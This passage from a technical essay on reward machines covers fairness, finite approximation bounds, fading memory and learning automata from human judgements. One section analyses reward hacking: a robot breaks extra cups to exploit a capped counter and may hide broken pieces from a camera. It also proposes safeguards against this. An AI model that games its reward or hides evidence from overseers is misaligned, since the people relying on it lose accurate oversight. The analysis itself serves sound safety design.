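Unlike the regulator, a family would probably prefer a risk of 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, all else being equal. The regulator's threshold makes more sense as a condition for letting a robot into the home. Someone can check that condition separately, by testing the robot over many lifts, and use rewards for the rest.

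### The fairness of having had a chance

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond described a case where probability seems to matter for its own sake. Suppose residents A and B have equal claims to one concert ticket, and it would be equally good for either to get it. Diamond thought that tossing a coin would be better than giving the ticket to A, because it would give B a fair chance.

The toss's expected reward is the average of the rewards for its two outcomes, so no choice of rewards can make the toss better than both direct choices. The same is true of the random choice of which resident to help first.

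Diamond's preference violates the independence axiom, one of the conditions from which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility maximisation. The axiom implies that a lottery between two equally good outcomes is as good as either. Subramani and colleagues observe that, when only finitely many trajectories are possible, a ranking of lotteries over them must violate independence or a continuity axiom if it cannot be expressed by giving each trajectory a number and comparing expected values. They ask whether objectives that violate either axiom are reasonable. Diamond's example suggests that some are, since many people would agree that B has a complaint if nobody tossed a coin.

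The designer can answer this complaint by making the toss a labelled event. The machine starts in a state called "no toss yet". The label "A wins the toss" moves it to "ticket for A", "B wins the toss" moves it to "ticket for B", and later tosses change nothing. Giving the ticket to the winner earns a reward of 1, and giving it to anyone else, or without a toss, earns 0, so tossing the coin and respecting the result now earns more than handing the ticket straight to A. The philosopher John Broome has defended expected utility in a similar way, by counting the unfairness to B as part of the outcome.

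The machine's memory also settles what the robot should do after the toss. If A wins, the robot can again either give A the ticket or toss a coin, and the original reason for tossing seems to apply again. But the state "ticket for A" records that B has already had her chance. This value depends on history, but three states are enough to represent it.

Establishing that the chance was fair is harder. If A wins with a loaded coin, the visible events can be the same as with a fair one. The labelling function takes only the transition $(s, a, s')$ as input, so it can tell the two cases apart only if the state or the action differs, for example in which coin the robot used. If the robot draws lots inside its own software, B's chance may have been one half or zero, and the events in the flat will not show which, so more memory of those events would not help. The family could inspect the software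 or give B a coin to toss.

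## Finite approximations for bounded tasks

Counters and stacks make a machine exact by letting its memory grow. A defender of reward machines can instead keep the memory finite and accept some error. A finite abstraction is a finite machine that merges histories which the true values would distinguish, such as those that leave A 40 turns ahead and those that leave A 41 ahead. It must misjudge some histories, but a robot with a limited job may never encounter them, or may lose very little when it does. Several theorems limit this loss, though most of the difficulty is in meeting their conditions.

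### Exact for the first n steps

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and a machine gives the right reward for the first $n$ steps and 0 from then on. The rewards it leaves out add up to at most

$$\gamma^n + \gamma^{n+1} + \gamma^{n+2} + \cdots = \frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}.$$

In a 2022 paper on planning from compressed histories, Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues use this bound to relate endless tasks to ones that end. When $\gamma = 0.9$ and the largest possible total is 10, keeping the error below 0.01 takes 66 steps. When $\gamma = 0.99$ and the largest possible total is 100, it takes 917 steps.

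Cutting off later rewards can lower a policy's total by at most 0.01 and can never raise it, so a robot that picks the policy with the highest truncated total does at most 0.01 worse than it would with the best policy.

The size of the machine depends on what it has to remember in those 66 steps. Suppose each evening has one of four labels, for music chosen by A, by B, by a guest or by nobody. To reward the 66th evening correctly, a machine that remembers everything must store every history of up to 65 evenings, which takes

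$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + \cdots + 4^{65} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{39}$$

states. Under the equal-turns rule only the lead matters, and 131 states cover every lead from 65 in A's favour to 65 in B's. Even that is more than the machine needs. A lead of 34 or more cannot return to level within 66 evenings, so one state can represent all such leads, and 68 states are enough.

This guarantee applies to the total calculated from the first evening. After $k$ evenings, the possible error in the remaining total is $\gamma^{n-k}/(1-\gamma)$, which rises to 10 when $k = n$. If the robot receives a reward of 0 from then on, it has no reason to prefer one action over another.

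The guarantee also depends on the discount factor reflecting how much people care about the future. If each step lasts a second, $\gamma = 0.9$ makes everything after about a minute negligible. If each step lasts a day, the machine can leave out a debt due in three months. Designers often choose a discount factor to speed up learning, and that choice is not evidence that the resident cares so little about next season.

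### Nearly right after every history

A machine can also be slightly wrong all the time. If its reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward after every history, it misjudges the total for any policy by at most

$$\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \cdots = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The reward machine may overrate the policy it ranks highest by up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ and underrate the best policy by the same amount, so the robot loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss is at most 0.2. For a task of $H$ steps without discounting, the bound is $2H\varepsilon$. Subramanian and colleagues prove both bounds as part of a more general result that also allows for errors in predicting how the memory will change. A reward machine has no such errors because the label determines its next state exactly.

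The 100-state machine for a resident who gradually stops minding about privacy meets the condition. Its weight is off by at most 0.01, so its reward for an entry is off by at most 0.02, and the robot loses at most 0.4.

The equal-turns task does not meet this condition. For any finite machine, there are two histories that deserve rewards of 0 and 1 but receive the same reward, so the machine is wrong by at least 0.5 on one of them. With an error of 0.5, the theorem's limit on the loss is $2 \times 0.5/0.1 = 10$, which is the largest total the robot could earn, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Missing labels have the same effect. If a prank and a fall are both labeled "alarm", the machine must give the same reward for entering in both cases. The right reward is −0.4 for a prank and +0.8 for a fall, so the machine is wrong by at least 0.6 in one of them.

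Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, restate the theorem in a form that gives late errors less weight. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the largest possible error at step $t$, the $\varepsilon$ in the formula becomes

$$(1-\gamma)\left(\varepsilon_1 + \gamma\varepsilon_2 + \gamma^2\varepsilon_3 + \cdots\right).$$

For a machine that is exact for 66 steps and then wrong by up to 1, this equals $\gamma^{66}$, and the loss is at most about 0.02. The loss therefore stays small if large errors come late enough or if constant errors are small enough.

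Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, merges histories according to what the agent can still achieve. For each history and each action, Hutter takes the highest expected total reward available after that action. Two histories share a state if these totals are within $\varepsilon$ of each other for every action, and a policy based on the merged states loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. To keep the loss below $\varepsilon'$ with $m$ actions to choose from, the number of states never has to exceed

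$$\left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{m}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, two actions and an acceptable loss of 1, that comes to nine million. The number holds for any world and any rewards between 0 and 1, so it covers equal turns.

These nine million states do not form a reward machine, because an automaton must compute its next state from its present state and the latest label, whereas Hutter's map can use the whole history every time. Once A is far enough ahead, one more turn hardly changes what the robot can still earn, so all large leads share a state. When B begins to catch up, the full history shows when the lead is back to 30, but an automaton that has merged the large leads cannot determine this. Hutter also admits that anyone who knew the optimal totals well enough to draw the map would already know the best policy. The result is more useful for learning, because a program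 searching for good ways to merge histories can consider many more of them.

### Letting the past fade

A machine can also forget gradually. Kumar and Yeoh take this approach to fairness in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*. They store one number $z$ for each person and update it at every step by

$$z_t = \lambda z_{t-1} + u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the benefit the person receives at that step and $\lambda$ is a decay factor between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$ only the latest benefit counts. At $\lambda = 1$ the number is an ordinary running total, which they call perfect recall.

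If no single benefit exceeds $u_{\max}$, a running total can reach $(t+1)u_{\max}$ by step $t$ (counting from step 0) and so has no limit. With $\lambda$ below 1, the stored number never exceeds

$$u_{\max}(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \cdots) = \frac{u_{\max}}{1-\lambda}.$$

For benefits of at most 1 and $\lambda = 0.9$, the stored total stays below 10 however long the robot runs. Kumar and Yeoh also consider more general memories, which multiply a list of stored numbers by a fixed matrix before adding the new benefits. Such a memory stays bounded for every possible sequence of benefits only if old contributions shrink toward zero.

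They suggest choosing $\lambda$ by its half-life, the number of steps after which a benefit counts for half as much. The effective window, $1/(1-\lambda)$, is the number of recent steps that would have the same total weight if each counted in full. The last two columns below give the storage needed for benefits of at most 1 in bins of width 0.1.

| Decay factor | Half-life in steps | Effective window | Bins per person | Combinations for five people |
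|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 5 | 50 | about $3 \times 10^8$ |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 100 | $10^{10}$ |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 1,000 | $10^{15}$ |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 10,000 | $10^{20}$ |

Forgetting past turns changes what the machine treats as fair. Suppose A chooses the music on all 90 evenings that B spends in hospital, and the robot uses $\lambda = 0.9$. When B comes home, A's stored number is about 10 and B's is 0. If B then chooses every evening, B's number overtakes A's on the seventh, although A has still had 83 more turns. Kumar and Yeoh would regard this as an advantage in some cases. In their example, Alice is the only participant for ten steps, and then Bob joins. A machine with perfect recall may give Bob everything until he catches up, which they say could be unfair to Alice because Bob wasn't there to miss out. B, unlike Bob, arguably did miss out, but the formula treats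 the two cases alike.

In Kumar and Yeoh's experiment, a program hands out two items at every step to two of ten people. Each item's value to a person is a random number between 0 and 1, except that two privileged people always value it at 0.8 or more. A program that maximised only total value would keep favouring those two. The reward puts 90% of its weight on changes in a fairness measure, computed from the stored numbers, and 10% on the value handed out. Kumar and Yeoh tried two fairness measures, the worst-off person's stored number and the logarithm of Nash welfare. They trained each program ten times, for a million steps each time, with episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps. They compared the results by measuring inequality in the true totals, without any forgetting.

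With perfect recall, the program learned to share well in episodes of up to 500 steps. At 10,000 steps, it was no fairer than a program with no memory. Programs with fading memories learned to share at every episode length. For Nash welfare, $\lambda = 0.9$ was enough, but the worst-off measure needed 0.99, which Kumar and Yeoh attribute to its less frequent feedback.

Programs trained on a measure of recent shares did better on a measure of total shares. This is good evidence that a machine with the wrong rewards can still lead to the right behaviour. But the same two people had the advantage throughout, so a program that kept recent shares equal would also keep the totals roughly equal. A case with one long absence, like B's, would be a harder test.

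The failure of perfect recall is less conclusive. A million training steps cover 10,000 episodes of 100 steps but only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps, so programs had far fewer chances to learn to finish the long ones. Kumar and Yeoh acknowledge in an appendix that some of the weaker programs seemed to be catching up as training ended, and that perfect recall should succeed given enough time. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the decay factor affects both what the program remembers and what it is rewarded for.

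### From a bounded number to a finite machine

A limit that doesn't depend on the horizon can still be enormous. At $\lambda = 0.9$, five people require $10^{10}$ combinations of bins, and the ten people in the experiment would require $10^{20}$. Running totals would require far more, with $10^{25}$ combinations for five people after 10,000 steps, but even $10^{10}$ rows are too many for anyone to write in a table or for a robot to visit.

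The program in the experiment received the stored values as unbinned real numbers, of which there are infinitely many between 0 and 10. To get a finite machine, a designer has to round after every step, and rounding can prevent forgetting. Suppose the robot wrongs the resident, the machine stores 0.4, and nothing else happens. The next value should be $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$, but rounding to the nearest 0.1 gives 0.4 again, so the machine never forgets the wrong. Stored values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 also stay the same. Rounding down instead takes the value from 0.4 to 0 in four steps, when it should still be about 0.26.

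Each step adds a rounding error of at most 0.05, and old errors fade by a factor of 0.9 per step, so the accumulated error is at most $0.05/(1-0.9) = 0.5$. Bins a tenth as wide reduce that to 0.05 but require 1,000 bins per person. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves a similar result for a planner that rounds its estimates of the world's state. The errors shrink in proportion to the grid spacing, provided that a small change in the state has only a proportionally small effect on costs, measurements and later states. A rule that gives a reward of 1 only when two fading totals are exactly equal does not meet that condition.

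Storing a finite window of recent events is a more reliable repair. The machine keeps the last few labels, adding the newest and dropping the oldest, so every event disappears after a fixed time. It computes the faded totals directly from the stored labels, so rounding errors don't accumulate. For equal turns with only the labels A and B, a machine that stores the previous 29 turns can take 30 into account, including the latest. The dropped turns would add at most $0.9^{30}/0.1 \approx 0.42$ to anyone's total.

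The window needs about a billion states, while two totals in bins of 0.1 need only $101^2 = 10{,}201$ and have a similar worst-case error of 0.5. Designers who can tolerate a small permanent residue may reasonably prefer the bins.

Windows also help a robot that must guess something hidden, such as whether the resident is asleep behind a closed door. Sinha and Mahajan point out that a window is not, in general, an exact summary of the past. Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, prove that it can still be nearly as good as the full history, with a loss that shrinks exponentially as the window lengthens. *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMDPs with Continuous Spaces* (2024) gives bounds for compressed histories when observations vary continuously, as sound levels do.

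Kara and Yüksel's result requires old information to lose its relevance. They measure this with a coefficient $c$ between 0 and 1, which compares what can happen next from different states. It is 1 if the next state has the same probabilities wherever the world is now, and 0 if some two states have no possible next state in common. A second coefficient, $c'$, does the same for what the robot observes. Take two observers who start with different guesses, neither of which rules anything out, and then see the same events. After $n$ steps the expected gap between their beliefs is at most

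$$2\alpha^n, \qquad \alpha = (1-c)(2-c'),$$

on a scale where 2 is complete disagreement. If both coefficients are 0.5, then $\alpha = 0.75$ and the gap after ten steps is at most 0.11. Sleep is probably like this, because a noise from six hours ago says little about whether she is awake now.

Two different debts, however, can have no possible next debt in common. From a debt of three cups, the next debt might be two, three or four, and from a debt of ten, it might be nine, ten or eleven. So $c = 0$, $\alpha$ is at least 1, and the theorem gives no guarantee for any window. If someone forgets the first seven breakages, watching the cupboard for another month will not recover them.

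### How a robot can exploit merged histories

Designers often give a counter a maximum. Suppose the machine counts broken cups but stops at three. If the robot breaks ten cups, the counter shows 3. After three replacements it shows 0, as if the robot had replaced every cup, although seven are still missing.

This causes a more serious problem for a robot that is learning to maximise reward. The earlier rule for cups gave +1 for each replacement the robot owed, which would reward it for breaking cups in order to replace them. Suppose instead that the robot receives a penalty of 0.1 a day for each cup it owes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, owing one more cup permanently reduces its total discounted reward by $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$. Leaving replacements aside, suppose also that rushing the washing-up earns 0.5 for the time saved but breaks a cup every time. Each rushed day is then worth $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$,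 so the robot should always take care.

Always rushing earns $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$ for time saved. The capped counter penalizes only the first three breakages, for a total of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$. Constant rushing therefore has a value of +2.29 under the machine, compared with 0 for constant care, although its true value is −5.

A higher cap helps less than one might expect. The table gives the change in total reward when the robot switches from taking care to always rushing.

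| Maximum count | Starting with no cups owed | Starting with one cup owed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +2.29 | +3.10 |
| 7 | −0.22 | +0.31 |
| none | −5 | −5 |

If only the first seven breakages are penalized, a robot that starts with a clean record has no incentive to rush. After one accident, only six more breakages would be penalized, and it becomes worthwhile for the robot to break six more items so that any further breakages bring no penalty. A test that always started with a full cupboard would miss this change in incentives.

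*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a stand-in reward hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Its example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, it is safe to treat them all as worth 1. If the kitchen is worth 3, treating them as equal is unsafe, because the robot will prefer cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, to cleaning the kitchen alone. The paper explains that one can overlook details only if, taken together, they matter less than any detail one keeps. A capped counter fails this condition because it overlooks every breakage after the cap, and there is no limit to how much those breakages matter together.

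Skalse and colleagues also prove that if the robot may choose any policy, including ones that act at random, a stand-in is never safe in this sense unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally. They acknowledge that this standard is very strict, since a reversal between two policies counts even if no robot would ever learn either one. The washing-up example does not depend on such an unlikely reversal, because rushing is the policy with the higher reward.

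This can happen even when results in normal use are good. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy did. A careful robot rarely owes more than three cups, so on its records the capped counter and the true debt agree almost perfectly. They diverge only when a robot learns to seek out the histories that the counter merges.

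Merging can mislead a robot even when the merged histories call for the same action. Hutter gives an example with two situations and two actions. The situations could be a resident being rested or tired, and the actions could be a robot suggesting a long or short walk. Only the immediate reward counts, and the long walk earns more whether she is rested (1 versus 1/2) or tired (1/6 versus 0). But a long walk always leaves her tired, while a short one leaves her rested half the time. If the robot merges the two situations, constant long walks earn an average of 1/6 and constant short walks earn 1/4, so it chooses short walks. Hutter notes that similar examples exist for every discount factor below 1.

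The values a robot learns for a merged state also depend on how it behaved during training. Sinha and Mahajan describe this for Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Without merging, Q-learning reaches the same estimates however the robot behaves, as long as the robot tries every action in every state often enough. Merging makes the estimates depend on how often each of the merged histories came up.

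### Asking a person, limiting the task and checking

The simplest way to handle a full counter is to add a state called "out of range". When the robot breaks a fourth cup, the machine enters this state, in which rushing earns no reward and the robot loses an extra 0.1 each day until it calls the family. The machine always detects a full counter, because "three owed" is already one of its states and "cup broken" is already one of its labels, whereas a robot can fail to recognise a situation that nobody listed.

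If the family responds to this state by resetting the count to zero, a robot that owes three cups gains by breaking a fourth. If they replace the extra cup and return the machine to "three owed", the robot can rush again, break another and call them again, earning 0.5 each time with little penalty. The fourth breakage should therefore carry a single penalty of 1, equal to the actual loss from a breakage, and the machine should then return to "three owed". That penalty gives the robot a reason to hide the pieces before the camera sees them, so the label has to come from something the robot cannot easily control, such as a weekly count of the cups in the cupboard.

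The family also needs a log outside the machine, because the machine's state is the same whether the robot owes four cups or forty. Without a log, they would have to rely on the robot's own report. With one, the arrangement resembles how many organisations handle money, where staff settle small sums by simple rules and refer large ones to someone with access to the accounts.

Another protection is to limit the task. If the robot washes up once a day, breaks at most one cup each time and settles its debts with the family every Sunday, it never owes more than seven cups, so eight states can track the debt exactly. The flat may also set a limit. If it contains 12 cups and nobody brings in more until the robot has settled its debt, 13 states are enough. Skalse and colleagues' results support this approach. They prove that any finite set of policies has a safe stand-in that is neither trivial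 nor equivalent to the true reward. The designer still has to find that stand-in, and the robot has to use only policies in the set.

A designer can check which histories the robot can reach. With 200 environment states, 13 possible debts and a counter that shows 0 to 3, there are at most $200 \times 13 \times 4 = 10{,}400$ combinations. A program can follow every action from the starting point and report each combination in which the capped machine gives the wrong reward. It can also compute the best policy under the capped machine and score it with the full count. In the washing-up example, this would reveal the score of −5 before the robot was used. The check depends on a correct model of the flat. If a neighbour lends the resident six glasses, the robot can reach debts that the program did not check.

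A finite approximation is therefore good enough only for a particular robot with a particular job. The designer has to show that its errors stay small after every history the robot can reach, including histories the robot would reach only because the approximation rewards them. Larger errors are acceptable late in the task if the people affected care correspondingly less about later events. Where the approximation reaches its limit, it must hand over to a person, and the robot must not gain reward by reaching that limit.

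The error must also be small compared with the worst thing that could go wrong. Because falls are rare, even the robot that never enters the bedroom would meet a guarantee that the average loss is at most 0.2. A family could accept the 68-state machine for evenings of music and never notice its mistakes, but for falls they should ask the designer for a limit on the error after an alarm, however rare alarms are.

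## What human demonstrations and judgements can show

Suppose the family records every event label in the flat for a year, and the reward they think the robot deserved at each step. Some finite machine fits this record, however odd, as long as the family never gave different rewards after the same sequence of labels. The machine can have a separate state for every sequence in the record, arranged as a tree that branches wherever two sequences diverge. Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, start from such a tree and look for states to merge.

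A finite record therefore can't show that someone's values need infinitely many states. It also can't show that finitely many are enough, because a machine that fits 40 evenings of music may fail on the 41st. But it can rule out machines with too few states. By the history-class test, if each pair among ten histories requires different rewards after some continuation, every machine that fits has at least ten states. More evidence can raise this minimum.

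If "alarm, entry" earned +0.8 in March and −0.4 in June, no deterministic automaton that reads only those labels can fit both scores. The contradiction may mean that a label is missing, someone made a mistake, or the resident changed her mind.

### Learning from examples and from questions

Demonstrations usually show only what is acceptable. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that no method can learn every regular language from examples of this kind alone. Suppose the resident accepts either up to some fixed number of check-ins a night or any number, and the robot sees only nights that she accepted. We show it nights with at most one check-in until it settles on a limit of one, as it must if it can learn that limit. Then we add nights with two until it settles on a limit of two, and so on. The robot never stops revising its answer, although a resident with no limit could have produced the whole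 series of nights. So a robot that can learn every finite limit cannot also learn that a resident has no limit.

The problem disappears if the robot eventually sees the correct reward for every sequence. It can list all possible machines from smallest to largest and always choose the first that fits the rewards seen so far. If the true values need $n$ states, it will eventually settle on a correct machine with $n$ states, but will never know that it has. The search can also be very slow. Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton that fits a given set of examples is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also give fast methods for many other problems that have no known ones.

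Three short traces from the home-care robot show what such a search has to work with.

| Trace | Rewards |
|---|---|
| entry | −0.4 |
| alarm, entry | 0, +0.8 |
| alarm, all-clear, entry | 0, 0, −0.4 |

The tree for these traces has six states. The starting state and the state after "alarm" cannot merge, because an entry earns −0.4 from one and +0.8 from the other. The state after "alarm, all-clear" can merge with the starting state, and the other three are ends of traces, so they can merge with anything. That leaves two states, but the traces don't determine which state follows an entry during an emergency. The emergency might last until the all-clear, or it might end as soon as the robot goes in. The traces also don't determine which state follows an entry in ordinary times, a second alarm, or an all-clear when there was no alarm. Each of these four transitions could lead to either state,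 so $2^4 = 16$ two-state machines fit.

Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, L\*, avoids this ambiguity by choosing which questions to put to a teacher. It can request the correct output after any sequence, and it can submit a complete machine for the teacher to check. If the machine is wrong, the teacher must give a counterexample. Suppose the robot knows that only entries earn rewards. It then asks what an entry would earn after each of these histories.

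| History | Reward for an entry next |
|---|---|
| nothing yet | −0.4 |
| alarm | +0.8 |
| entry | −0.4 |
| all-clear | −0.4 |
| alarm, entry | +0.8 |
| alarm, alarm | +0.8 |
| alarm, all-clear | −0.4 |

The first two rows differ, so they become the two states. The other rows show where each label leads, and seven answers rule out all but one of the sixteen machines. If the resident also wants the robot to ask first after three false alarms, she rejects this machine and gives a counterexample. The algorithm adds every prefix of the counterexample as a new row. When two rows match but the same label leads from them to rows that differ, it adds a column that distinguishes them. For values with finitely many history classes, the algorithm finds the smallest correct machine, and the number of questions it needs grows polynomially with the number of states and the length of the counterexamples.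 For equal turns, it would never finish, because every machine it proposed would have a counterexample.

The difficulty is that nobody can compare a machine with their own values over every possible sequence. The usual substitute is to test randomly chosen sequences. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, calculate that the $k$th proposed machine needs

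$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{d} + k \ln 2\right)$$

tests, rounded up, to ensure that the final machine is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of such sequences, with probability at least $1-d$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $d = 0.05$, the first machine needs 369. This is a weak guarantee for rare events. The rule about three false alarms uses six labels, which form 1,679,616 sequences of eight steps. The two-state machine gives a wrong reward on only one of them, in which "alarm, false alarm" occurs three times before a last alarm and an unasked entry.

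Hsiung and colleagues' own algorithm, REMAP, has the teacher compare two sequences, which they argue is easier for people than giving numbers. It fills its table with unknowns, merges two of them whenever the teacher judges the sequences equally good, and uses a constraint solver to choose numbers consistent with all the answers. If the smallest machine has $n$ states and there are $m$ possible rewards, REMAP proposes at most $n + m - 1$ machines. It attaches rewards to states, so the robot's two-state machine becomes a four-state machine with three rewards, and six proposals are enough.

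This is less natural for people than it sounds, because the analysis assumes that the teacher gives the exact reward for every counterexample. The comparisons also concern only the reward at the last step of each sequence, whereas someone comparing two days would probably judge each day as a whole. Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 tasks in two grid games, with a perfectly consistent program as the teacher. When the teacher answered exactly whether each proposed machine was right, REMAP always learned the right one. Their fitted curve gives about 1,460 comparisons for 1,000 sequences. If a person answered 10% of these wrongly, any of the roughly 146 errors could produce a contradiction or a false distinction.

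### Inferring memory from behaviour

People's behaviour is easier to collect than their judgements, but it doesn't include rewards. In *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022) first search for an automaton with a limited number of states that fits an expert's demonstrations, then use inverse reinforcement learning to look for rewards that would explain the expert's choices. On four office tasks, such as fetching coffee before going to the office, their method succeeded and two methods without memory failed. Behaviour can therefore show that some memory is needed. However, the search favours automata that narrow down which label comes next, so a state may reflect a predictable routine rather than anything the expert values.

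A stricter method uses only differences in behaviour. If an agent acts differently in the same environment state after two histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* uses this principle when the labels are known. Shehab and colleagues (2026) infer the labels too, by encoding the differences as constraints for a logic solver. They prove that histories of up to $|S|u^2$ steps are enough, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u$ is an upper limit on the number of machine states. For the flat's 200 environment states and a limit of eight machine states, that is 12,800 steps.

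In their tests, far shorter histories were enough. In a simulated warehouse with 16 cells, a robot had to collect and deliver goods while avoiding a danger zone. More than 150,000 labelled machines fitted its behaviour over histories of three steps. The algorithm kept 10,000 of these and looked for pairs of longer histories on which a sample of the machines split roughly evenly. By 12 steps, all 15 trials with the larger sample had narrowed the candidates to 12, which differed only in the names of their states and labels. Randomly chosen pairs barely narrowed the candidates, even at 20 steps.

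These results don't test whether a finite automaton can capture human values, because the method requires an upper limit on the number of states before it starts. It also requires the exact probability of each action after each history, for an agent that is optimal in a particular mathematical sense. Assuming the agent is optimal supplies the negative examples missing from Gold's problem, since whatever an optimal agent avoids must be worse. We can't draw that inference from the actions of a carer who merely does an acceptable job.

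Even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour leaves much about their values undecided. A carer who never enters unasked in ordinary times might think that entering unasked deserves a penalty of 0.4 or of 4. If there have never been three false alarms, her behaviour can't show what she would want after them. If she checks on the resident every third hour, she may think this is the right interval or may be following a rota. Asking about imagined cases can help with all three, although people don't always do what they say they would.

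### Extra states that have nothing to do with values

An inferred machine can also have too many states. In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos (2024) work from unlabelled records of states, actions and rewards. They look for conflicts, in which the same transition earned different rewards. An integer program, which searches for the best whole-number solution to a set of constraints, then assigns each step to a machine state so that no conflict remains. They start with two states, add another whenever no solution exists, and minimise the number of triggers that change the state. Meanwhile, an agent keeps exploring and reports new conflicts.

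The agent learned to perform four simulated office tasks optimally, with total solving times from a tenth of a second to more than three hours. To save time, Hyde and Santos did not allow the machine to return to a state it had left. This restriction was harmless in their tasks, but it would be misleading in the flat, where every alarm and every all-clear would need a new state. A record of ten emergencies could need 21 states when two are enough. The method can also find too few states. When the agent had to deliver coffee and mail, which it could collect in either order, it sometimes settled on one order and never encountered the conflicts that would have revealed the remaining states.

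Hidden facts about the world are another source of extra states. Suppose the robot earns +0.8 for reaching the resident after an alarm, but she sometimes locks her door and the robot can't see the lock. The same attempt to enter then earns different rewards depending on whether she locked the door earlier. Her values seem to depend on history, although only the state of the lock does. To address this, Wu and colleagues first infer a transition machine, which predicts what the agent will observe next. They add its state to each observation before inferring the reward machine. They prove that both machines will be the smallest correct ones if the traces cover every state and transition and contain evidence to distinguish every pair of states.

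In a simulated grid of 625 cells, this method found a reward machine with two states. Without the information from the transition machine, the same algorithm produced 15 states from 10,000 traces and 218 from 1,000. Adding traces can never shrink the smallest machine that fits them, yet here the smaller set of traces produced the larger machine. The algorithm merges states one pair at a time, and with little evidence an early mistake can probably force many unnecessary distinctions later. Drawing conclusions from the number of states therefore requires knowing whether the algorithm finds the true minimum.

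Noisy rewards have a similar effect. Corazza and colleagues point out that a method designed for exact rewards either finds no machine or adds states to account for the noise. In their two simulated environments, mining and farming, an older method kept trying larger machines until it ran out of time. Their method allows each observed reward to differ from the machine's average by up to a known margin, and tries machines with one state, then two, and so on, until one fits. They prove that it eventually finds a machine with the right average rewards, provided the noise doesn't hide the differences between average rewards.

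With a margin of 0.6, a one-state machine that gives 0.2 for every entry fits both −0.4 and +0.8, so the emergency state disappears. A smaller margin preserves the state but can't accommodate a person who occasionally gives the ordinary answer in an emergency by mistake, because that mistake is as large as the difference the method is meant to detect.

### Learning people's value systems

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) first use comparisons between courses of action to learn what each value means in a given setting. They then infer from an agent's choices how much weight it gives to each value. In their example, a short route through a city scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, while a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight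 of sustainability rates the city route at −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4, and so takes the motorway.

The model measures how well a course of action serves a value by adding up the rewards for its individual steps, and it assumes that the weights are fixed. Its rewards are therefore Markovian, so an earlier alarm makes no difference unless the environment state records it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also published a related method for whole societies in 2026, which groups people with similar weights but still adds up rewards for individual steps. It matched the preferences of simulated agents in about 97% of test comparisons in a firefighting task and 91% in a driving task. Those agents had fixed weights by design, so the results can't show whether fixed weights suit people. If a real person's values depended on history, the method would show only that no group fitted that person well.

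A researcher could test whether a person's values depend on history by fitting machines with one, two and more states to that person's comparisons, then checking which best predicts comparisons left out of the fitting. If two states predicted better than one, that would be evidence of history dependence, but it wouldn't show how much memory the person's values require.

### Counting states as traces get longer

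A more informative test is to collect judgements on longer and longer traces and track how the smallest machine that fits them grows. The table shows what would happen for four rules if the researcher had correct rewards for every trace up to a given length. The rule in the last column has two kinds of duty, and the robot earns a reward of 1 for finishing the most recent open duty and 0 for anything else.

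| Longest trace | Alarm and all-clear | Three false alarms | Equal turns | Interrupted duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 15 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 31 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 11 | 63 |

For traces of even length $n$, equal turns needs $n + 1$ states and the interrupted duties need $2^{n/2+1} - 1$. Steady growth therefore suggests counting, while growth by a constant factor suggests nesting. If the number of states stops growing, that supports a finite account but doesn't prove it. In the third column, the false-alarm rule is indistinguishable from the simple alarm rule for up to seven steps, then jumps from two states to eight. Growth can also stop at longer traces, as it would if the residents ignored any lead above 20.

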